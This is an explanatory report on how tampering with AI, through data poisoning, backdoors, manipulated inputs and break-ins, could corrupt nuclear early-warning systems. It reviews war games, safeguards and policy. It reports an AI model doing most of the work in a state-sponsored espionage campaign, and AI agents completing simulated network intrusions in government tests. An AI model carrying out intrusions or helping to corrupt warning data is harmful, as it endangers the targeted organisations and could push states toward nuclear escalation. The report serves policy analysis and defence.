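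Hershkovitz also reports that criminals offer "data poisoning-as-a-service". He cites academic papers and trade articles, none of which appears to document a sale to someone who used it against a government. Some artists openly poison data with Nightshade, a tool developed at the University of Chicago that alters images so that they damage any image generator trained on them without permission.

These methods work because the targets are public. They could corrupt material that intelligence analysts read, but a small group would need an insider, a supplier with access, or help from a state to falsify a radar track. Hershkovitz notes that states sometimes hire criminals so they can deny responsibility. With such backing, a group may be able to do more than its own resources would allow.

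Langner argues that attacks like Stuxnet don't require a nation-state's resources, since other attackers can copy its methods. That seems right for civilian plants, which use standard industrial controllers that anyone can buy and practise on. The argument is much less convincing for missile warning systems, because their software isn't for sale and Langner's analysis shows how much inside knowledge Stuxnet required.

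### AI as a help to intruders

AI may reduce the skill an attacker needs for a break-in. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why publicly known cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers could not confidently predict the results, secrecy rules made operations hard to organise, and too few experts were available to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI, especially agents that pursue a goal with some independence, to relieve mainly the shortage of experts.

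British government tests support the claim about skill, at least on simulated networks. In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results for seven models on a mock company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the same amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A few weeks later the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

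The institute's networks had no defenders watching for intruders. The models also did much worse on industrial equipment. The newest models in the March study completed, on average, fewer than two steps of a seven-step attack on a simulated control system, a setting somewhat closer to Natanz or a radar site than an office network is. Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what the models now available to an attacker can do.

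Attackers have also used AI in real operations. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, Anthropic detected a sophisticated espionage campaign in September 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign, which targeted about thirty organisations, to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and estimated that its own Claude model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude's output also included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic did not report that the attackers falsified anything.

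The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* reports researchers' concern that AI agents will help attackers find hidden ways into networks, where they can plant malicious code and create secret accounts. According to Legis1, the service's July update on the subject concluded that less sophisticated criminal groups could now conduct large-scale attacks. Eight months earlier, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) was more cautious, calling the precise capabilities and timeline unknown. The 2026 tests have removed some of that uncertainty for poorly defended networks, but little for isolated military ones.

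An attacker who wants to corrupt a nuclear warning has to break into the system and know what to change. AI has made clear progress on breaking in. Knowing what to change still depends on secret details that a model trained on public text cannot supply, such as how a particular display orders its tracks or what officers would find suspicious. Predicting the effects is even harder, because they depend on how people react when frightened. Of Sulmeyer's three obstacles, this may be the one that protects nuclear warning most, and he expects AI to ease it less than it eases the shortage of experts.

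AI could still change how attackers study an isolated network. Stuxnet's makers had to learn most of what they needed before they released it, because the program might have no contact with them once it was inside. An AI agent could in principle examine the network after getting in and adapt to what it found. It would need either an outside connection or enough computing power on the infected machines to run a capable model. An alert administrator might notice either.

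### The absence of a public case

No public record shows that anyone has poisoned or otherwise tampered with AI in a nuclear warning system. There is also no confirmed public case of a state poisoning another state's military AI of any kind.

The more likely such an operation is to become public, the more reassuring it is to have heard of none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some state has secretly tampered with another's warning AI. If such an operation had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 5 per cent. If that chance were only 10 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

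The higher figure seems more suitable for a fabricated attack that reached American leaders, because hundreds of people would see the alert and the alarms of 1979 and 1980 soon became public. The lower figure suits an unused backdoor. The attacker would keep it secret to preserve it, and many victims would never find it. A victim who did might also say nothing, to avoid alarming allies or revealing how it was found.

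Governments might also mistake tampering for an accident. There is no evidence that tampering caused the false report about the Chinese ship, but an investigator who accepted "the AI made it up" as the explanation would not have looked for planted documents.

Stuxnet went unrecognised for years. In 2007 someone uploaded a sample of the early version to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious software, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Security researchers noticed Stuxnet only in 2010, when they found the later, less careful version. Langner thinks that without it they might never have discovered the early version, which replayed false readings.

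## Expert studies and exercises on nuclear escalation

With no public case to study, researchers have used scenarios, expert interviews and exercises with officials to try to work out how tampering could lead to nuclear war. Much of this work concerns strategic stability, which RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026) defines as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), published by the Stockholm peace-research institute SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer define it more narrowly, as a condition in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to launch a first nuclear strike.

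### Five paths to nuclear use

In a false-warning scenario, an attacker makes a missile-warning system or an intelligence picture show an attack that is not happening. Officers believe it, and the leader puts forces on alert or fires before the supposed warheads land. An alert is much more likely than a launch, but it is also dangerous because the other side may see bombers dispersing and submarines leaving port and raise its own alert, which would seem to confirm the original false warning.

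For tampering to lead to a launch, independent checks must fail or come too late, and the country must be able and willing to fire on warning alone. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards launch on warning, so SIPRI's description of China may be out of date.

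In a hidden attack, the attacker suppresses the warning of a real strike and destroys the victim's weapons before its leaders can respond. This assumes that surprise would decide the outcome, which is doubtful against a country with missile submarines at sea. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes how British submarine commanders carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a strike destroys the government. Blinding Britain's warning system would therefore not remove its ability to retaliate. SIPRI expects the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain able to survive an attack in the near term, but is more concerned about smaller arsenals such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.

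**Paralysis** occurs when leaders distrust all their information and cannot decide what to do. Wehsener and colleagues write that poisoned data can give an attacker a "liar's dividend", meaning that people who know some information is false begin to doubt the rest. Paralysis is harmful only if delay is. A country whose weapons would survive an attack can usually wait safely, and during a false alarm its hesitation might prevent a war. The danger is greater if a rival sees the confusion as an opportunity, or if leaders respond by giving local commanders authority to launch, as many teams did in the war game with hacked nuclear command.

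In one path to escalation, defenders find an intruder in a warning network and conclude that a first strike is coming. The intruder may only have been spying, or preparing for a war that might never happen, and the same access could serve either purpose. This path requires the defenders to blame a nuclear rival and believe the worst explanation, but it doesn't require the intruder to have changed anything. Wehsener and colleagues warn that interference could add to the pressure on nuclear commanders to use their weapons before losing them. They also think it is probably best to assume that intruders are already inside NC3. A government that expected intruders might stay calmer when it found one, though it would have less confidence in its warnings.

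In an **entanglement** scenario, an attacker corrupts a conventional system that turns out to also have a nuclear role. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system supporting both conventional and nuclear weapons. The victim responds as if to an attack on its nuclear deterrent. This assumes that the victim does not know, or does not believe, that the attacker's aim was limited. Official doctrine makes this misunderstanding more dangerous. The 2018 US *Nuclear Posture Review* listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

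Entanglement is the path with the most believable motive, because the attacker wants only an ordinary military advantage. It is also the one where the attacker is least likely to consider the nuclear consequences.

### Distrust in a table-top exercise

The most detailed exercise on distrust of AI in nuclear command comes from a 2023 study by Wehsener and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California. Players acted as national security advisers to a leader in a crisis among four fictional countries. The game had countries adopt AI first for separate tasks, then to fuse data and support decisions. Later rounds introduced attacks on the decision-support software and AI for choosing targets.

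Players trusted human sources more than machines. They repeatedly asked how they could know that nobody had poisoned their data, and worried most when leaders relied on a single system that combined several data streams. This matches the theoretical concern about shared fusion software. Some players proposed going back to the last dataset they trusted, but others questioned whether this was technically possible.

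Players distrusted the AI but were willing to leave it running during the crisis to measure its accuracy. Some who would test it were uncomfortable using it. Testing the AI without using it might be hard in practice, because an adviser who has seen an alarming forecast cannot easily ignore it, even after everyone has agreed that it is only a test.

The software's purpose also mattered. Players had few objections to a program for reducing casualties but many to one that estimated the risk of escalation. Technical experts were more comfortable with AI that suggested ideas for people to check than with AI whose predictions people would treat as verified. The same program could be used either way, so testing only the program would not show whether it was safe to use.

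AI researchers took part at every stage, and Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without them. The researchers doubted whether the fictional systems were realistic, whereas policymakers tended to distrust anything hard to understand. A real crisis meeting might include no AI specialist. Leaders might then never ask about poisoning, or might first hear of it during the crisis.

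In another exercise, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), industry and government players each waited for the other to judge the AI tools. As the organisers gave AI a larger role in decisions, industry players expected government players to use it decisively. Government players replied that industry had the expertise and that the tools were untrustworthy. The report does not describe the crisis as nuclear, but the same confusion could arise in any command centre that depends on commercial models.

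This distrust seems to contradict research on automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop summary, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), cites considerable evidence that people trust machines more than other people and may follow them even when there are obvious reasons not to. The explanation may be that players discussing an unfamiliar AI system have good reason to sound cautious, while an officer who has used the same software every day for years may have stopped thinking about whether to trust it. Some workshop participants expected older leaders to resist AI, while others said that leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do.

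### Telling an attack from a malfunction

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) is the newest study on AI tampering and strategic stability. RAND Europe carried it out for the British Foreign Office and published it on 29 September. It covers attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure. RAND argues that most research on AI and strategy examines what happens when AI works, and that few people have studied what would happen if an adversary disrupted it.

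RAND analysed five scenarios in the study and reported findings on several problems, including credibility. If adversaries or allies think British military AI is easy to attack, they may doubt Britain's ability to defend itself or its allies, even if the AI is secure.

Attacks on AI systems can also be hard to attribute. These systems can fail without any interference, so a government might struggle to tell a malfunction from an attack. It could retaliate against a country that did nothing, or dismiss a real attack as a malfunction and restart the system with the intruder still inside. RAND adds that wider access to the technology gives non-state groups more opportunity to carry out attacks, which makes attribution harder. A government would then have to consider criminals and third countries as well as its main rival.

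Kunertova (2026) reaches the same conclusion about malfunctions in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She argues that complex AI systems will have accidents in normal operation, and that these will make foreign interference harder to detect. Her report is more sceptical than RAND's on other questions, so their agreement here makes the conclusion somewhat more credible.

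RAND also finds that attackers may have an advantage over defenders when AI is the target. Saltini suggests this could be because an attack often takes less skill and money than building the system it targets, and because making AI more resistant to attack often makes it perform worse. A 2022 RAND feasibility study by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this advantage, since it found many attacks for hiding objects impractical, but it excluded network break-ins and false targets.

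RAND's finding on entanglement is the one most directly about nuclear weapons. Because conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, RAND sees a greater risk that a state will attack NC3 by accident. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop raised a similar concern about the defender's own software, which is that an AI model adopted for a conventional purpose could gradually come into use elsewhere as people grew used to it. An attacker might then have no way of knowing that a logistics model, for example, now contributed to a nuclear assessment.

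### Whether AI creates a new kind of weakness

Experts worried about AI tampering well before today's language models. RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear war for its 2018 paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* The paper reported that many of the experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI system by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. It also warned that states' belief in a capability might affect deterrence, whether or not the capability existed.

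Kunertova partly disagrees, arguing that military AI brings no vulnerability that differs in kind from existing cyber risks, and that people remain the weakest part of the system because attackers can deceive them with ordinary phishing emails. She thinks AI does change the consequences of an attack once commanders depend on it to see and decide. Saltini, by contrast, has argued that AI systems are vulnerable in ways that traditional military platforms are not, though she says some of the methods used against them are not unique to AI.

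Much of this dispute is about what counts as new. Falsified sensor data and altered screens are old problems, as Stuxnet showed. A backdoor planted through training data, without touching the software, has no close equivalent in hand-written code, but it is still a kind of supply-chain attack, which security specialists already know about. In practice, the poisoning experiments suggest that ordinary checks would often miss such a backdoor.

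Kunertova also argues that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use. She thinks leaders will respond to effects on the ground, such as the choice of target and the number of casualties. She based the report on desk research, expert interviews, future scenarios and a closed workshop in Washington. Workshop participants ranked possible responses to an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a swarm of AI-controlled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered it highly escalatory and politically unacceptable to disable the drones' electronics with a nuclear explosion.

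This is useful evidence about whether NATO would use a nuclear weapon against AI-controlled drones. It is much less informative about tampering with a warning, because the participants knew what had attacked them. A false missile warning makes leaders believe in an attack that has not happened. They could fire without changing their threshold for using nuclear weapons, because they wrongly thought an enemy had crossed it.

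### Whether AI could prevent false alarms

AI might also reduce the danger of false warnings. A model trained on many examples of sunlight reflecting from clouds might have recognised that the Soviet alarm of 1983 was false. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI could correct human biases and give leaders a more balanced analysis. Others thought it could give leaders more time to decide.

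*AI for Strategic Warning* (2025) argues for using AI in intelligence work. Its publisher, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is an American organisation that promotes national competitiveness in AI. The organisation sees promise in using AI to track signs of conflict more accurately with larger and more varied data, and to set out possible outcomes immediately after a shock. The second use could be especially valuable in regions that intelligence services usually neglect.

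Better early information could make leaders less likely to misread a radar alarm, but the extra data would also give an adversary more places to plant falsehoods. The benefits for missile warning are largely untested, since no public trial compares the false-alarm rate of a machine-learning model with that of the current rules.

SIPRI also points out that predictive software can do well on problems governed by physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but may fail when it has to infer intentions. Officers can check a predicted impact point against another radar's track, but they have no comparable way to check a forecast that a rival is about to attack. This makes such forecasts more attractive to a deceiver.

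Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that faster analysis could encourage faster decisions and leave leaders with less time overall. They also noted that governments could gain decision time in other ways, including changes to doctrine, and that the United States had no agreed method for comparing these with AI. The Federation considers early warning a fairly low-stakes use of AI as long as it relies on older, rule-based software to combine data. Participants were more concerned about generative models, which produce new text or images.

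### Whether nuclear systems are too well protected

Some specialists think missile-warning systems are too isolated, and have too many backups, for tampering to be decisive. Participants with government experience told the Federation's workshop that many military systems were extremely outdated and hard to combine with AI, and that people are unwilling to take risks with nuclear command. An attacker cannot poison a model that the warning system does not use, and would also have to deceive backup command posts and crews at the sensor sites.

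This argument is strong for American missile warning as it probably works now, but weaker for the intelligence picture. Isolating a system also doesn't fully protect it. Wehsener and colleagues point out that Stuxnet reached a plant cut off from the internet. They add that contractors can give intruders a way in, as the SolarWinds operation showed in 2020, when attackers hid malicious code in a supplier's software updates.

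Backups help only if they do not share the main system's weakness. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) lists among the main factors in nuclear risk whether AI becomes a single point of failure, the role of humans, and the balance between attack and defence. An old warning system with many separate parts could do well on the first two factors even if AI made cyberattacks easier.

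"Decide anything" is also a high standard. Tampering might not start a war in quiet times but could still influence a leader who already expected an attack. The probabilities calculated earlier show how much the meaning of an alarm depends on what officers believed before it sounded.

### Why a rival might or might not attack a warning system

A state that fakes a missile attack risks provoking a real one. Even a state that only wants to hide its own activity may frighten the victim into assuming an attack is coming. In a crisis, a state that does not intend to attack benefits if its opponent can see clearly that no missiles are coming. Nuclear powers therefore have a strong reason not to tamper with each other's warning systems.

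A simple calculation shows how strong. Suppose that tampering would bring a military gain of $G$, that a nuclear launch in response would cost the attacker $L$, and that the tampering raises the chance of such a launch by $q$. An attacker who weighs only these two effects should go ahead only if

$$G > qL, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{G}{L}$$

If the loss from a nuclear launch would be 10,000 times as great as the gain from tampering, then tampering is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a launch by less than one in 10,000. Because effects are as hard to predict as Sulmeyer describes, no attacker could estimate so small a risk with confidence. A cautious state should therefore refrain from tampering.

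The argument is weaker for a state that already expects a nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will strike them. They believe the rival would retaliate against an open first strike 95 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent of the time if they corrupted its warning. If they count any nuclear strike on their country as an equal disaster, waiting looks better than attacking openly, but attacking under cover of the tampering looks best. Analysts call a capability destabilising when it changes the apparent best choice from restraint to a first strike, as the tampering does here.

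Military analysts do see value in such capabilities. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (2025), a report by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists offensive tasks that new technologies might affect, including deceiving an adversary's surveillance and disrupting its analysis of incoming attacks. The list describes what would help an attacker and is not evidence that any state plans to do it. In the war game described earlier, most teams that had a way to hack their rival's nuclear command used it once the crisis was severe. Their attack disabled launches and did not fake a warning, so it did not risk provoking a response with a false alarm.

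Fear of a rival's AI could make a state either less or more likely to interfere with it. Participants at the Federation's workshop worried that states would assume the worst about a rival and believe it had connected its early-warning system to an automatic launch. A state that believed this would be foolish to fake an attack, but it would have a stronger motive to disable the system. Kunertova recommends that NATO deter adversaries partly by keeping its sensitive AI opaque to them. This secrecy would make tampering harder to plan, but it might also encourage adversaries to assume the worst.

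Several kinds of attackers would not make this calculation. A group that wanted two nuclear powers to fight each other might have little to lose from retaliation against either of them, although it would struggle to reach a missile-warning system. A military unit trying to corrupt a conventional targeting system might never consider the nuclear risk. Homeland Security News Wire makes the general point that poisoned data can do far more damage than the attacker intended, including escalation. An intelligence service might also install a backdoor in peacetime with no plan to use it, assuming that an unused backdoor is harmless, which is true only until someone discovers it.

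### What workshops can establish

The studies differ in method and sponsor, but all depend heavily on expert judgement.

| Study | Method | People involved | Sponsor or partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wehsener and colleagues, 2023 | Interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise | Officials, academics and engineers | US State Department |
| Federation of American Scientists, February 2025 | One-day unclassified workshop | 30 participants | Future of Life Institute |
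| Institute for Security and Technology, April 2025 | One-day workshop on four written scenarios | More than 60 participants | Longview Philanthropy |
| SIPRI, June 2025 | Conceptual analysis | Two authors | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Kunertova, March 2026 | Desk research, interviews, a closed workshop and future scenarios | Policy experts and scholars | NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist |
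| RAND, September 2026 | Analysis of five scenarios | RAND Europe researchers | British Foreign Office |

The April 2025 workshop shows how much a scenario's design can matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes four hypothetical worlds that differ in how far states put AI into nuclear command and what international rules they accept. In three of the four, AI errors have already caused near misses or false alarms. In the most stable world, most nuclear powers have agreed on rules because of close calls over Ukraine and Taiwan, and AI has reduced false alarms. In the least equal world, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have rushed to install AI that is easy to hack and deceive.

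The organisers asked participants not to "fight the scenario". This is sensible for a one-day meeting, since participants could otherwise spend all of it arguing about whether the premise was realistic. But it means that they can explore, for example, what would follow from fragile AI in Pakistan without testing whether Pakistan is likely to build it. If participants conclude that AI could cause false alarms, they may just be repeating what the organisers wrote.

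The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Philip Reiner co-wrote the 2023 study and helped design the 2025 workshop. Sylvia Mishra, who also helped design the workshop, has written other work with him on AI in nuclear command. Andrew Lohn co-wrote both RAND's 2018 paper and its more sceptical 2022 feasibility study, so studies with a shared author do not always agree. RAND Europe's recent work comes from a series of linked studies for one British government programme, according to RAND's *Implications of emerging technologies on strategic stability* (2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* builds on meetings it held with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Most participants in these workshops are anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many attended more than one.

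Larger surveys could reduce the influence of a few regular participants, and respondents can answer without deferring to more senior participants. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 practitioners on AI in military, intelligence and other security work. But even in a survey of that size, respondents who have read the same few reports may repeat the same assumptions.

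A more basic problem is that no one can check experts' predictions about a nuclear crisis that has not happened. Wehsener and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had mostly just theorised that attacks on nuclear command would be escalatory, and had not answered how escalatory they would be or by what path. They nevertheless write in their summary that the project "validated many well-established risks". Interviews and a table-top exercise are useful for showing that experts share a concern and why, but they cannot establish that the concern is correct.

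These studies and exercises often lack the people whose reactions matter most. Wehsener and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Moscow and Beijing had largely avoided discussions of these risks. They describe a Russian military that remembers past false alarms but also fears missing a real attack, and that worries about poisoned data while seeking more sources of information. Those fears could make Russian officers slow to believe a warning or quick to act on one. If the officers found American code in their own warning network, their response would depend heavily on which fear was stronger, and participants in exercises in Washington and California can only guess which it would be.

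## Safeguards, rules and agreements between states

Public documents describe many technical measures that make tampering harder and many government rules against it, but they seldom show which ones protect nuclear warning systems today, because governments keep most audits of those systems secret. Most of the available evidence comes from other military systems and from ordinary software.

### Designing a system that is harder to deceive

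| Safeguard | Tampering it blocks | Tampering it leaves open | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Most break-ins from a distance | Poison in models or data that staff bring in, insiders, false sensor inputs | Mixed, since Stuxnet reached an isolated plant |
| Signed data and provenance records | Changes made after signing | Falsehoods already there at signing, changes on the final screen | Strong for the mathematics, but no public test in missile warning |
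| Warning path without AI | Poisoned models, inputs designed to fool them, a corrupted fusion program | False data from the sensors themselves | Direct calls to sensor sites exposed the false attack of 1979 |
| Separate suppliers for separate channels | A backdoor or break-in at one supplier | Data and mistakes that the suppliers share | Software experiments suggest a partial benefit |
| Fallback procedures and drills | None, though they limit the damage | All forms, until someone notices | Very little |

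An isolated network has no connection to the internet. If data has to come in, engineers can install a data diode, which physically limits traffic to one direction. Malicious code inside the network then cannot send information out. But an AI system needs regular updates from outside. If the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models applied to a warning network, staff might carry a new model into it about twelve times a year, and isolating the network would not reveal what each model contained.

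Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and who has changed it. It usually relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the publisher of a dataset records a hash for every picture, someone who later buys the expired web domain that hosted one of them cannot swap in a different picture without being noticed. The hash does not protect against someone who edited a Wikipedia page the day before the publisher copied it, because the publisher then records the poisoned page as the original. Signing sensor messages likewise does not protect against data that was false before it was signed.

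A path from sensor to officer that contains no learned model is probably the most valuable of these designs for missile warning, because an independent report adds so much to two that come through the same fusion program. If crews consult this path only after the AI raises an alarm, they may catch a fabricated attack but will miss a hidden one. To catch a hidden attack, the simpler path has to raise alarms by itself, which adds false alarms. Commanders then need a rule for what to do when the two paths disagree, and crews have to stay practised at reading raw data.

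Buying the software for each channel from a different supplier protects against one corrupt supplier, but the channels may still fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers separately write the same program, which decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and ran each version on a million test cases. More than one version failed in 1,255 cases, far more than independent errors would produce. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

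Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions. Neither experiment involved an attacker. Two companies that train on the same web text could also both take in the same poisoned data.

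When crews no longer trust a system, a fallback procedure tells them what to use instead, such as an earlier model or the old rule-based software. An earlier model helps only if it was trained before the data was poisoned, and investigators may not know when that happened. RAND recommends recovery plans and fallback options for NC3 and for command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. It also recommends that governments review every significant attack on AI to find the cause and judge the strategic effects.

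Drills can show whether crews notice tampering and how quickly they switch to the fallback. A realistic drill has to show crews a convincing false attack, but a test scenario on live screens caused the 1979 alert. Drill equipment therefore has to stay separate from the live system, which makes the drills less realistic.

### Guidance on securing AI data

The main official advice on poisoned data is *AI Data Security*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued in May 2025. Its intended readers include owners of national security systems, the US government's term for networks that handle intelligence, military command and similar work. It covers three risks: an unreliable data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which live data gradually stops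 resembling the training data.

The agencies recommend hashes and digital signatures, encryption, strict limits on access, and a provenance log that staff can add to but not rewrite. They describe the attacks through expired web domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits, and suggest that buyers ask suppliers to certify their data and models as free of known malicious material. This is sound advice against changes to data that was originally good. However, a supplier can only certify the absence of material it can detect, and current detectors and filters missed a good deal in the poisoning experiments.

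The guidance is voluntary and includes no audit of who follows it. Some of it assumes a choice of sources, which an intelligence agency watching a remote missile base may not have.

CISA and its partners added advice in December 2025 on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run power stations, pipelines and other machinery. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, not to let language models make those decisions, and to build in fallbacks for when AI fails. A missile-warning centre has similar needs, but the advice is for civilian infrastructure.

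### What auditors and testers have found

The guidance offers some reassurance, but the findings of public audits outweigh it. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 and reported that testers had routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems then in development. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators saw, and could manipulate the system.

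That is output tampering, and the testers did it with fairly simple tools. In one test the intrusion alarm detected them, but users had learned to ignore it because it was always red. One programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Some officials told the GAO that the tests were unrealistic. The GAO thought the systems might be more vulnerable than the tests showed, because testers had limited time and did not try everything a serious opponent would.

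The GAO did not name the systems, and nothing in the report shows that missile warning was among them. A 2018 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general dealt more directly with missile systems. It examined how five sites protected technical information about missile defence, and found unlocked server racks, unencrypted portable drives, and a software weakness, first identified in 1990, that one site had not fixed. The audit covered the security of documents rather than live warning data, but those documents could supply some of the inside knowledge needed to make a convincing fake.

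In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found more testing and better access to experts. But three of the five weapon contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them, so the suppliers had little reason to build in protection.

In its defence act for 2022, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of attack. No detailed findings are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses that auditors found elsewhere also exist in the warning systems, which have stricter controls and older equipment than most.

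Few of these tests dealt with AI. In its programme description *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says researchers have confirmed the theoretical risk of poisoning and of printed patches, but mostly in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield. It adds that nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of military AI in the field "remain largely unknown".

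The programme, SABER, is meant to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in DARPA's announcement that the military has no well-developed way to assess the AI it already uses. He is especially interested in how an adversary might combine different attacks. Learning this would be useful for nuclear warning, where an intruder might, for instance, corrupt an intelligence database and then fake a matching radar track.

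SABER may not provide the answer. DARPA's call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, describes its subject as battlefield systems, including ground and air autonomy, which suggests drones and vehicles. Lessons about a drone's camera may apply to satellite photographs but not to summaries of intelligence reports. The programme is also young. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for one participant in February 2026, and no test results appear to be public.

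The Pentagon may have less capacity to test. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate bill the article describes would have the same office check that military AI works "against adaptive adversaries".

### Promises of human control

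Most official statements about AI and nuclear weapons concern who decides whether to use the weapons. The broadest American one, in the 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* (quoted by guests on ChinaTalk), promises to keep a "human in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Chris McGuire recalls that when he suggested such a pledge in 2021, Pentagon officials thought it odd that anyone would need one.

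The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning and intelligence that precede it. Britain and France adopted similar language later that year in a joint working paper with the United States, though Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. He also records that an early draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI included the same wording, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

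China accepted a narrower version, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information on which a leader bases it. After their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on the issue in the White House, considers that a success by the standards of nuclear diplomacy with China, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement."

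None of these promises would stop a tampered warning from leading to war. If a president saw a fabricated attack on a screen, consulted advisers for eight minutes and ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the decision. Even the 2022 wording requires only that a person take part in informing the president. An analyst took part in producing the false report about the Chinese ship, and armed forces were still sent towards the ship because of it. To deal with tampering, a pledge would have to require that the person be able to check the AI's conclusion against evidence the AI has not handled.

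The pledges offer some protection against this threat. A person who must approve a launch may notice that something is wrong with the data, as officers did during Cold War false alarms, whereas an automatic system would act on it at once. The pledges therefore rule out the worst case, an automatic launch based on corrupted data, but they do not prevent the more likely one, in which the data misleads the people making the decision.

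Shanahan suggests a rule better suited to the problem, under which anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear options would have to disclose it. A leader who knew that AI had written a summary could at least ask for the sources. The rule would be hard to apply to a report that started in another agency for another purpose and reached the nuclear staff without a label.

### American law

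Congress writes most of its military AI law into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. *Section 1638* of the act for 2025, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces, is the provision most directly about AI and nuclear weapons. It sets an American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and gives three examples: how weapons function, "the validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision.

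All three examples concern orders going out to the forces rather than warnings coming in. The section mentions early warning only in its opening statement of opinion, which supports using AI to make warning networks more secure and calls for "particular care" that AI does not expose strategic assets to compromise. As a statement of policy, the section tells officials what Congress wants but sets no test, deadline or penalty and gives no one a means of enforcing it.

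The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of its main nuclear provisions, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, describes none about AI. Section 1513, one of the act's general rules on military AI, comes closest in current American law to addressing the threat. It requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning, adversarial tampering and insider threats, and then to apply it to contractors (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

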